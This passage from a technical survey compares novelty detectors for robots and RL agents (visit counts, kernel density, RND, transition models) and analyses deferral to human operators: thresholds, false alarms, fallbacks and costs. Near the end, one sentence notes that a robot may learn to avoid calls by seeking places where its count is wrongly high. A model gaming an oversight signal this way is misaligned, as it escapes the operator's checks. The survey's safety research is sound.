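The benchmark included neither hashed counts nor RND. Its closest stand-in for a hashed count is kernel density, which adds up a weight for every past state, with smaller weights for more distant states. ACE's averaged counts similarly add up weights that shrink with angle. Kernel density has no table collisions and needs no random planes, so a hashed count could easily do worse on the same states.

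Kernel density was the best of the eight on regime switches, with an AUROC of 0.997, and on stuck actuators, with 0.919. A regime switch moves the readings into a range that the training data never covered, the kind of change a count should catch. Kernel density detects a stuck actuator only indirectly, through the unusual states that the wrong engine command soon drives the craft into.

On average, kernel density would make a poor alarm. A threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous steps would also flag 61% of the normal ones, and even for stuck actuators it would flag 51%. Mittag and colleagues set thresholds using normal flights. With those thresholds, kernel density took an average of 163 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, counting episodes without an alarm as 334 steps.

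| Anomaly | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | Transition ensemble | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 |
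| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 |
| Dynamics scaling | Transition ensemble | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Transition ensemble | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 |
| Gradual drift | Transition ensemble | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 |

The transition ensemble ranked faulty steps well but often raised its alarm very late or not at all. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal steps, so one odd step in that set could make the alarm insensitive. A lower threshold would have raised the alarm sooner but caused more false alarms. Performance also depends heavily on the size of the fault. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.927 when dynamics scaling enlarged each change in the state by 120%, but 0.608 when it enlarged each change by 15%.

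Delayed readings were hard for every detector to identify. Each delayed state is one the craft passed through a moment earlier, so it looks normal by itself. A count of states could hardly detect the delay, however many visits it had recorded.

### More environments and simpler detectors

Those results come from one environment and one trained policy. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) then ran a broader test in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, with 15 detectors in six environments and ten separately trained policies in each. They chose the severity of every anomaly before running any detector so they could not favour one. The main comparison used the four anomalies they could control in all six environments: noise, readings set to zero, regime switches and stuck actuators.

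ACTI, a new detector, has two transition models. A forward model estimates how likely the next state is given the present state and action, and a reverse model estimates how likely the present state is given the next state and action. ACTI takes the difference between the logarithms of these likelihoods, measures how far that difference is from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages the result over the latest 20 steps. Its mean AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the transition ensemble, 0.827 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.715 for kernel density.

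A version with only the forward model had an AUROC statistically indistinguishable from that of the version with both forward and reverse models. It also raised its alarm about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Averaging over 20 steps rather than one raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.04 at middle severity. Kernel density was not averaged this way, which may explain a little of why it did worse. An agent could average its visit counts in the same way, but the study did not test this.

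The results by environment say more about where counts might work:

| Environment | Numbers per state | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | Transition ensemble | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.904 | 0.951 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.816 | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.769 | 0.890 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.652 | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.666 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
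| Breakout | 128 | 0.693 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.909 |

Kernel density beat Mahalanobis distance in the two environments with the fewest state dimensions and lost in the other four, by up to 0.29. This is consistent with distance concentration, since a density estimate needs near neighbours and a covariance matrix does not. The environments differ in other ways, so dimension may not fully explain the result. Neither method performed nearly as well as the transition ensemble in Acrobot or LunarLander.

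Kernel density was often little better than chance at detecting changed dynamics. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged the changes in state in Acrobot, kernel density had an AUROC of 0.554, against 0.948 for the transition ensemble. Acrobot's states stayed mostly within the familiar range while the rules connecting them changed, as on the waxed floor. In Breakout, however, kernel density did better than the transition ensemble on the same kind of fault, scoring 0.784 against 0.727.

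The study also tested whether a familiarity score improves a transition detector. It combined ACTI with a Mahalanobis score for state-action pairs, meant to catch an agent in unfamiliar territory where each transition is still predictable. The combination had no better AUROC than ACTI alone and took almost five steps longer to raise an alarm. But all four shared anomalies disturb transitions in some way, unlike the robot rolling smoothly into the car park, so the result is weak evidence against using a count alongside a transition model.

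Much simpler detectors can also do well. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) built *DEEDEE*, which calculates each sensor's average reading over the latest ten steps and how similar the latest reading is to the rest of that window. An isolation forest then scores these two numbers by how few random cuts it takes to separate them from normal examples. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the transition ensemble and 20 minutes for DEXTER, which calculates 794 features.

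DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than the transition ensemble in 11 of 12 tests with sensor noise that persists from one step to the next. The transition ensemble did better when severe faults changed how Reacher, a simulated robot arm, responded. It scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on four of five such faults, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on all five. Aljaafari and colleagues compared steps before and after each fault within the same episode, without a matched-time control, so the scores may partly reflect how long the episode had been running.

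DEEDEE suggests a better input for a count than the latest state alone. One untested approach is for a robot to hash a short summary of its recent readings, which would make a frozen or unusually jumpy sensor look new even if each reading was familiar.

### Robots that imitate people

Two studies of robot arms compared density, RND and other scores on camera images and joint positions. The robots learned from demonstrations, and the detectors had to predict failure from successful examples only, so the results measure how well novelty predicts failure.

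Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* and tried nine scores in it. They used four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and two tasks with real robot arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In some simulated runs, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through.

Two of the scores came from the same flow network. Density in observation space is the ordinary density of the observation. Computing it requires adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes space, which is hard to estimate in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Density in noise space leaves out this stretching and squeezing. The detector converts the observation O into a noise vector Z and uses |Z|² as the novelty score, because familiar observations should give vectors of a typical length.

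Density in noise space ranked first overall and RND second, with density in observation space behind both. Density in noise space was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the real arms. RND was among the top three in 10 of 16 and 8 of 12, but it was the outright best in only two of the simulated comparisons and none of those on the real arms.

Removing the stretching term avoids one source of error in ordinary density, but the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian still gets the most familiar noise-space score, even though almost no samples fall near it. An unfamiliar observation that the flow maps close to the centre would therefore look very safe.

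Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 50%. The best score for each task averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. They also noticed that learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images. A count on the same observations could have the same problem if the joint and gripper readings dominate the hash code.

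Römer and colleagues compared several of the same methods on three simulated tasks and two real ones. Their own system, FIPER, predicts failure only if two scores are both high over a short window. One is the RND score on the policy's embeddings. The other is the entropy of the robot's planned movements, which is high when the policy proposes many different movements rather than a few clear options.

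| Method | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 |
| Density in noise space | 0.69 |
| RND on observations | 0.67 |
| RND on actions | 0.62 |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 0.61 |

Noise-space density and RND rank in the same order as in FAIL-Detect, but the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of RND. RND on observations gave much earlier warnings, on average after 18% of the maximum run length, compared with 35% for noise-space density. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type based on its results on the same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

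Requiring both RND and action entropy to trigger the alarm helped because many unfamiliar situations were harmless. The combination caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm on 65% of successes. When either score could trigger the alarm, the system caught every failure but raised no alarm on only 5% of successes. A low visit count could replace RND, and action entropy would then filter out some of the count's false alarms. However, the system would raise no alarm when the policy was confident in an unfamiliar place.

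The nearest-cluster method, which is loosely related to coarse buckets, compresses the training embeddings, groups them around 64 centres and measures how far a new embedding is from the closest centre. It flagged about three-quarters of successful runs, which shows that grouping embeddings coarsely does not guarantee a useful alarm. Hashed counts might perform differently because they divide the space in another way and record how many embeddings fall in each part.

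### Novelty without a count of visits

Recent work on image classification has moved further from visit counts. Pasarkar and Dieng score a new image by how much it would increase the diversity of the training images, using the embeddings of a trained classifier. Their measure of diversity for a class is 1 divided by T, where T is the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings in that class. If a is the new image's average squared similarity to the class, then for a large class their exact formula reduces to roughly

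novelty = 2 × (1 − a/T)

after they multiply by the size of the class. Suppose that T is 0.64. A new image with an a of 0.64 has a novelty of 0, and one with an a of 0.32 has a novelty of 1. These values are the same whether the class has 500 images or 50,000. Pasarkar and Dieng multiply by the class size precisely to remove its effect, while a visit count exists to measure it.

In practice, the method keeps only the main direction and its strength for each class, then combines the scores of the classes to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. An optional correction compares the image with the training set as a whole. Pasarkar and Dieng tested the method against 11 other detectors on three image benchmarks. It achieved state-of-the-art results, even with only 1% of the training data. The same reduction would distort visit counts, because a place with 1,000 visits would have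 a count of about 10.

A good embedding and a rough outline of each class can therefore be enough to recognise unfamiliar kinds of image. This result does not help with the statistical argument for counts, which is that limiting the error of an estimate takes many visits, such as 185 rather than 2. It also does not transfer directly to a robot whose experience has no class labels.

### The missing comparison

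*A Neural Data Structure for Novelty Detection* (Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues, 2018) describes part of the fruit fly's smell circuit as a hashed novelty detector, a variant of a Bloom filter. An odour activates about 5% of some 2,000 cells, and similar odours activate overlapping sets. These cells excite an output neuron that signals novelty, and each exposure weakens the connections from the active cells. If a new odour shares 30 of its 100 active cells with a familiar one, and those 30 connections have weakened to zero, the output neuron responds at about 70% of full strength. The connections recover with time, so an odour can become novel again.

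This design gives a graded response, whereas an ordinary Bloom filter gives only yes or no. Dasgupta and colleagues turned it into an algorithm that outperformed earlier Bloom filters on several datasets. They compared filters with each other, so we can't tell from their results whether a filter would beat a transition model or RND at warning an agent that it is in unfamiliar territory.

The most direct test of hashed counts as a detector is still the evaluation of ACE, which was very fast but less accurate than LOF on three fixed datasets. The most important test here would compare hashed counts, RND and a transition model on the same agent and the same anomalies, with a matched-time control, but nobody appears to have published one. OOD-RL-Bench accepts new detectors without changes to its core, so the experiment would not be hard to run. It should include unfamiliar places with familiar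 dynamics, where counts have the best chance of adding useful information.

### When a count is still a sensible choice

A count suits an agent with little memory and a long stream of experience. If a robot records eight numbers ten times a second, a nearest-neighbour detector that stores every reading needs about 10 GB for a year. Six tables of a million counters take up a fixed 24 MB, although they do fill up. Mahalanobis distance needs even less memory, but it cannot represent two aisles with a gap between them.

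Counts also update immediately after each visit. A visit changes one counter in each table, while RND or a transition model needs further training, which may alter its scores for places that have not changed. If the owner waxes one aisle, they can set its counts to zero without changing the rest, provided that its buckets have their own counters. A neural network has no separate set of weights for that aisle that the owner could reset.

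The case for counts is strongest when a few numbers describe everything that matters. A robot with 100 floor squares, 8 headings and 5 speeds has 4,000 combinations, few enough to keep an exact count of each in a table. SimHash would be a bad choice here because it ignores distance from the origin and would give the positions (2, 3) and (20, 30) the same code. An ordinary grid avoids this and lets the owner see exactly which situations share a count.

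Such a table would work best alongside a transition model. The table would flag the car park on the robot's first visit, before anything went wrong, and the transition model would flag the waxed floor after the first slide.

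## What happens when an agent defers or acts cautiously on the signal

A robot that defers can fail even when its counts are accurate. Its owner may choose a bad threshold, the alarm may come too late, or the robot may be no safer after it stops, asks the operator for help or switches to a fallback policy.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold using only familiar examples. Suppose the owner picks 99 frames at random from ordinary shifts, keeps them out of the counts and looks up the count for each. The five lowest are 3, 8, 12, 15 and 21, so the owner sets the alarm to trigger on any count below 21. If the next familiar frame is exchangeable with these 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 frames is equally likely, it has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest. Any count below 21 would put it in that group, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

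With n calibration frames and a tolerated false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the kth lowest count, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The method works for any score, even one from a crude hash or network. The owner must keep the calibration frames out of the counts. Otherwise, each would add 1 to its own bucket and look more familiar than a new frame.

The 5% is an average over all familiar frames. If the freight lift makes up 1% of them, the alarm could go off on every ride and still stay within the limit. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 frames, the true rate for a particular set will often be anywhere from 3% to 7%. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one an hour would take at least 35,999 calibration frames.

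Exchangeability fails if the owner calibrates on a quiet Sunday and the robot works on a busy Monday. It also fails if the counts keep rising after calibration, or if the robot starts choosing its routes by their counts.

Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit how often the alarm misses unfamiliar scenes. With the 256-bit SimHash code from the earlier example, almost every familiar frame has a count of zero, so the fifth-lowest calibration count is also zero. No count can be below zero, so the alarm never goes off. It stays within the 5% false alarm limit but misses every unfamiliar scene.

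### A claimed guarantee of detection

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train five autoencoders to reconstruct an agent's next state, given its current one. They record the reconstruction errors over many steps in the training environment, sort them from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach this threshold, and the paper claims that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ for novel transitions.

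The paper gives no theorem for that rate, and none follows from the procedure. The calibration list contains only errors from the training environment, so it doesn't show how large errors on unfamiliar transitions will be. With δ at 5%, about 95% of familiar errors are above the threshold, so a detector with one autoencoder would flag about 95% of familiar transitions. With five autoencoders, the rate would be between 75% and 95%, depending on how often their errors are high together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high detection rate comes with a high false alarm rate.

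If we also assume that unfamiliar transitions tend to produce errors at least as large as familiar ones do, one autoencoder is guaranteed to detect at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions. With five autoencoders, the guarantee drops to at least 75%, because the alarm needs all five errors to be high. But the assumption can fail, because autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well.

In four simulated environments, the detector's overall AUROC was between 0.759 and 0.875, which was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than the best competing method. It could detect both rarely visited states and changed dynamics, which would otherwise require two detectors. However, AUROC doesn't give the detection rate at any one threshold.

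### How many alarms are correct

Suppose that 1% of the robot's steps are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of them. In 10,000 steps, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate for the other 9,900:

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.609 | 95 | 6,029 | 1.6% |
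| 0.01 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.001 | 95 | 10 | 91% |

The first rate is the average for kernel density, the method in OOD-RL-Bench most similar to a hashed count. An operator would answer about 63 false alarms for each correct one. The proportion of false alarms rises when unfamiliar steps are rarer. If one step in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about 1% of alarms would be correct even with a false positive rate of 0.01.

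An operator who receives so many false alarms may start to approve flagged steps without checking them. If they check only one in five, the system catches 19% of unfamiliar steps instead of the 95% that the detector flags. Tests that run the detector without an operator don't measure this loss.

The robot could wait for ten flagged frames in a row before it calls. This removes isolated false alarms, though it helps less when successive frames look alike and the errors come in runs. It also delays the call by about a second, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another metre.

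### Stopping, asking and falling back

In Plaut and colleagues' theorems, the mentor answers within the same step, but a human operator may take half a minute. A robot that asks for help therefore also needs a safe fallback action while it waits.

Stopping is often the easiest fallback, but it is sometimes the wrong one. A robot that stops in a forklift lane because it sees an unfamiliar pallet is in more danger than one that keeps driving. A backup policy trained on the same frames as the main policy may be no more competent in unfamiliar situations. SPIBB avoids part of this problem by falling back on the policy that generated the logged data, which has at least been in use.

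Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured how much delay and the choice of fallback matter. A simulated robot arm picked up a box and moved it to a target. In the training environment, the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and never dropped the box dangerously. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They then ran 100 episodes with each of five disturbances and tested three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest familiar state, another predicted sequences of states, and the third, PEDM, used an ensemble of transition models.

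By the usual measure, all three did well, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90. Haider and colleagues then set each threshold so that 99% of familiar steps passed, and checked whether the alarm came soon enough to help. For each dangerous drop, they replayed the episode and froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on until freezing prevented it. An alarm counted as timely only if it came by that point. These are the results for PEDM, the best of the three on average:

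| Disturbance | Dangerous drops in 100 episodes | Preventable by freezing | AUROC | Drops with a timely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% |
| Box that keeps moving | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% |

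Averaged over the disturbances, PEDM gave a timely alarm for 65% of the drops, the sequence detector for 55% and the nearest-state detector for 52%. All three also raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that needed no alarm. The nearest-state detector, the most like a visit count, did best of the three when the box started near the edge, with timely alarms for 92% of the drops. That rate was only 10% with the heavy box, whose weight is not part of the observed state.

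A high AUROC can mean little for safety, as the moving box shows. PEDM separated those episodes from normal ones almost perfectly, yet gave a timely alarm for fewer than a third of the drops. The fallback was much of the problem, because freezing the arm at any point would not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops. The published shares appear to include such drops. If so, even a perfect alarm would have averaged only 84%. For preventable drops, the alarm had to come an average of 10 to 20 steps ahead, depending on the disturbance.

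The test used one simulated task and one trained policy, and no person had to answer the alarms. A better fallback, such as lowering the box gently to the table, might have prevented more drops and needed less warning.

### Subtracting novelty from value

An agent can also act cautiously without an alarm, by subtracting novelty from value as in the anti-exploration framework of Rezaeifar and colleagues. Training moves the value estimate for each logged action towards

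r + γ × (Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the action the agent would take next, and b(s′, a′) is the novelty penalty for that action.

Rezaeifar and colleagues also showed that the method is a limiting case of a more common one, which pulls the agent's policy towards the behaviour in the log. The agent is therefore only as careful as that behaviour. If the log often shows robots cutting across the forklift lane, that action is familiar and has a small penalty.

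Graded caution also does little for an agent that is already in unfamiliar territory. If someone wheels the robot into the car park, every action there is unfamiliar, so subtracting a similar penalty from each one hardly changes which has the highest value. The method also has no step for calling the operator.

Theorems can show that an agent trained with such penalties performs at least as well as its model predicts. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial, explains that these results assume the penalty reliably reflects the model's error in each state. They therefore don't establish whether a novelty score reflects that error, which is what an owner would want to know.

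### Why random network distillation failed and then worked

Rezaeifar and colleagues had blamed RND's poor results on its failure to separate logged actions from unlogged ones. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on a simulated walking robot and found that RND separated logged actions from random and altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than the target network. They could not confirm that this caused the earlier result because the final settings were unpublished.

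Yet RND gave poor returns when they used it as a penalty. To find out why, they removed the rewards and value estimates and trained the agent mainly to reduce its novelty penalty. The agent should have learned to copy the logged actions, which have the lowest penalties. With most designs of the target network, it did not, and its actions sometimes moved further from the logged ones. The penalty marked unfamiliar actions correctly, but following its gradient did not lead the agent back to familiar ones.

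The design that worked, FiLM, uses the state to scale and shift the target network's internal features of the action. With it, the agent found the low-penalty actions, and the full method performed about as well as ensembles with dozens or hundreds of networks. With the same FiLM target, the average score on six datasets ranged from 67.3 to 99.9, depending on how the predictor combined state and action. Nikulin and colleagues also noticed that a predictor larger than the target could learn to match it even on unfamiliar actions, which would hide their novelty.

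The slope problem is worse for a hashed count, which is constant within a bucket and jumps at the edge, so the agent has no slope to follow. The agent can still learn from the count indirectly if training builds the penalty into value estimates that vary smoothly.

### Hashed and gridded counts as penalties

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-Based Conservatism* (Kim and Oh, 2023) uses counts in this indirect way. Its method, Count-MORL, learns a model of the environment from the log and uses estimated counts of state-action pairs to estimate how reliable that model is. Kim and Oh proved that the model's error shrinks as the count grows, and that an agent trained with the resulting caution is close to optimal. A version that gets its counts from hash codes outperformed earlier methods on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots.

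*Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* checks its counts directly, using a test modelled on one from Count-MORL. An agent took 10,000 random steps in small grid worlds, and the estimated counts matched the true ones exactly. The largest grid has 256 squares and four actions, so there are at most 1,024 square-action pairs to count. The match shows that the counter works, but a robot with a camera also needs a way to decide which frames should share a count.

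A simpler approach is to divide the range of each measurement into equal cells. Shen and Huang (2024), in *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count how often each cell comes up (n) and subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√n. They argue that in a linear environment, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, the penalty covers the true uncertainty if the cells are small enough and the constant factor is right.

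Small cells are impractical when an action has many dimensions. Five cells per dimension give 15,625 combinations for a six-dimensional action, and even two per dimension give nearly 17 million for a 24-dimensional one. For tasks with a simulated robot hand, whose actions have 24 to 28 dimensions, the published settings list a single cell per dimension. If all logged actions do fall into the same cell, the count can't distinguish common actions from rare ones.

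The grid has three other features that would be dangerous in an alarm:

- It turns each cell's coordinates into a single number, and two cells can get the same number. Shen and Huang give an example in which an action outside the logged range takes on the count of a frequently logged one. They argue that the policy will rarely choose such actions.
- The count rises whenever the policy selects an action during training. The penalty on an unlogged action therefore shrinks through repetition, although the log has gained no evidence about it.
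- Training uses only states from the log, so the method never has to judge an unfamiliar state. A deferring robot would need that judgement most.

### Penalising only some unfamiliar actions

A uniform penalty also discourages unfamiliar actions that would have worked well. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, a method that tries to distinguish these actions from bad ones. DOSER adds noise to an action and uses a diffusion model to remove it. If the restored action differs too much from the original, DOSER treats the action as unfamiliar. A learned model then predicts the state the action would lead to. DOSER penalises the action if that state is unfamiliar or worth less than the state the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise, it gives the action a bonus.

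On nine D4RL datasets, the full method averaged 93.2, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. A version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6. A version that penalised only the harmful ones, without the bonus, averaged 92.1 but did worse than the uniform penalty on three of the nine datasets. Being selective therefore helped, but only slightly. The predictions are also least reliable for unfamiliar actions, and Wang and colleagues list the predictions' dependence on the learned model as a limitation.

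*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty altogether and illustrates why with two slot machines. The log contains plays of only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays the first machine. If the second pays out 90% of the time, that agent misses about 40 payouts over 100 plays. The paper's agent instead tries the second machine briefly and keeps playing whichever is better. This policy is better when a bad try wastes one play, but not when it can destroy a robot.

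Their full method, NEUBAY, matched leading cautious methods across 33 datasets. It still uses novelty, but only to decide when to cut short the imagined sequences of steps on which the agent trains. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, also cut off imagined sequences that become too unfamiliar, but keep a penalty too. These cutoffs are the closest these methods come to an alarm with a threshold. The conditions are far more forgiving than in a warehouse, because a false alarm wastes only a little computation and stopping is always safe.

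### Why good returns do not validate the signal

High returns on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a novelty signal is accurate. In Nikulin and colleagues' experiments, RND recognised unfamiliar actions well, but the agent that used it performed badly. The grid with one cell per action dimension probably recognised very little, yet its agent scored 118.8 on a pen-turning task, ahead of two of its three rivals. NEUBAY reached competitive returns without any penalty.

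Tuning the penalty strength can also hide counts that are on the wrong scale, as it does with exploration bonuses. Shen and Huang used strengths from 0 to 70 on different datasets. The benchmarks test each agent in the same simulated environment that produced its log, so an agent that stays close to the logged behaviour can do well without having to recognise unfamiliar states. A direct test would compare the counts with known visits and measure how often they fail to flag unfamiliar states from outside the log.

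### The objection that novelty is not danger

Even a perfect novelty signal measures rarity rather than danger. A robot that relies on it to decide when to call the operator would call about a harmless new poster on the warehouse wall, but would drive without calling up a familiar ramp where it tips over once in 50 trips.

Haider and colleagues' experiment also includes harmless novelty. With the box near the table's edge, the arm succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes and dropped the box dangerously in only 12. They conclude that out-of-distribution detection is very sensitive but not specific, and that it can't determine whether an unfamiliar situation is a threat.

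A defender of counts can reply that deferral only requires novelty to correlate usefully with danger. In the same experiment, 198 dangerous drops occurred in 500 disturbed episodes and none in 100 normal ones. An agent that asked for help in unfamiliar conditions would have asked during the episodes with dangerous drops, although most of its requests would have been unnecessary.

Whether the correlation is useful depends on costs. A call is worth making if

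P(accident | alarm) × harm × share of accidents the call prevents > cost of the call

Suppose the robot would have ten accidents in 10,000 steps, each costing 500 times as much as a call, and that a call always prevents the accident. If the alarm triggers on 200 steps that include six of the accidents, 3% of alarms precede an accident, and each call saves 15 times its cost on average. If the alarm triggers on 6,000 steps that also include six accidents, each call saves only half its cost on average. Those steps are no more dangerous than the rest, so the owner would do as well choosing 6,000 steps at random.

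The reply therefore holds when accidents happen mostly in places with low counts, the alarm comes early enough, and the operator or fallback does better there than the robot. The owner also has to check these conditions with the robot acting on the alarm, because a robot that learns to avoid calls may seek out places where the count is wrongly high. Dangerous drops ranged from 12 to 68 per 100 episodes, so evidence from one set of disturbances may not apply to another.

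The reply fails when even one missed accident is intolerable. In both versions of the example, four of the ten accidents happen without an alarm. If one of them could kill someone, the owner needs a separate safeguard for familiar hazards, such as a rule that the robot always stops before the forklift lane, whatever the count.
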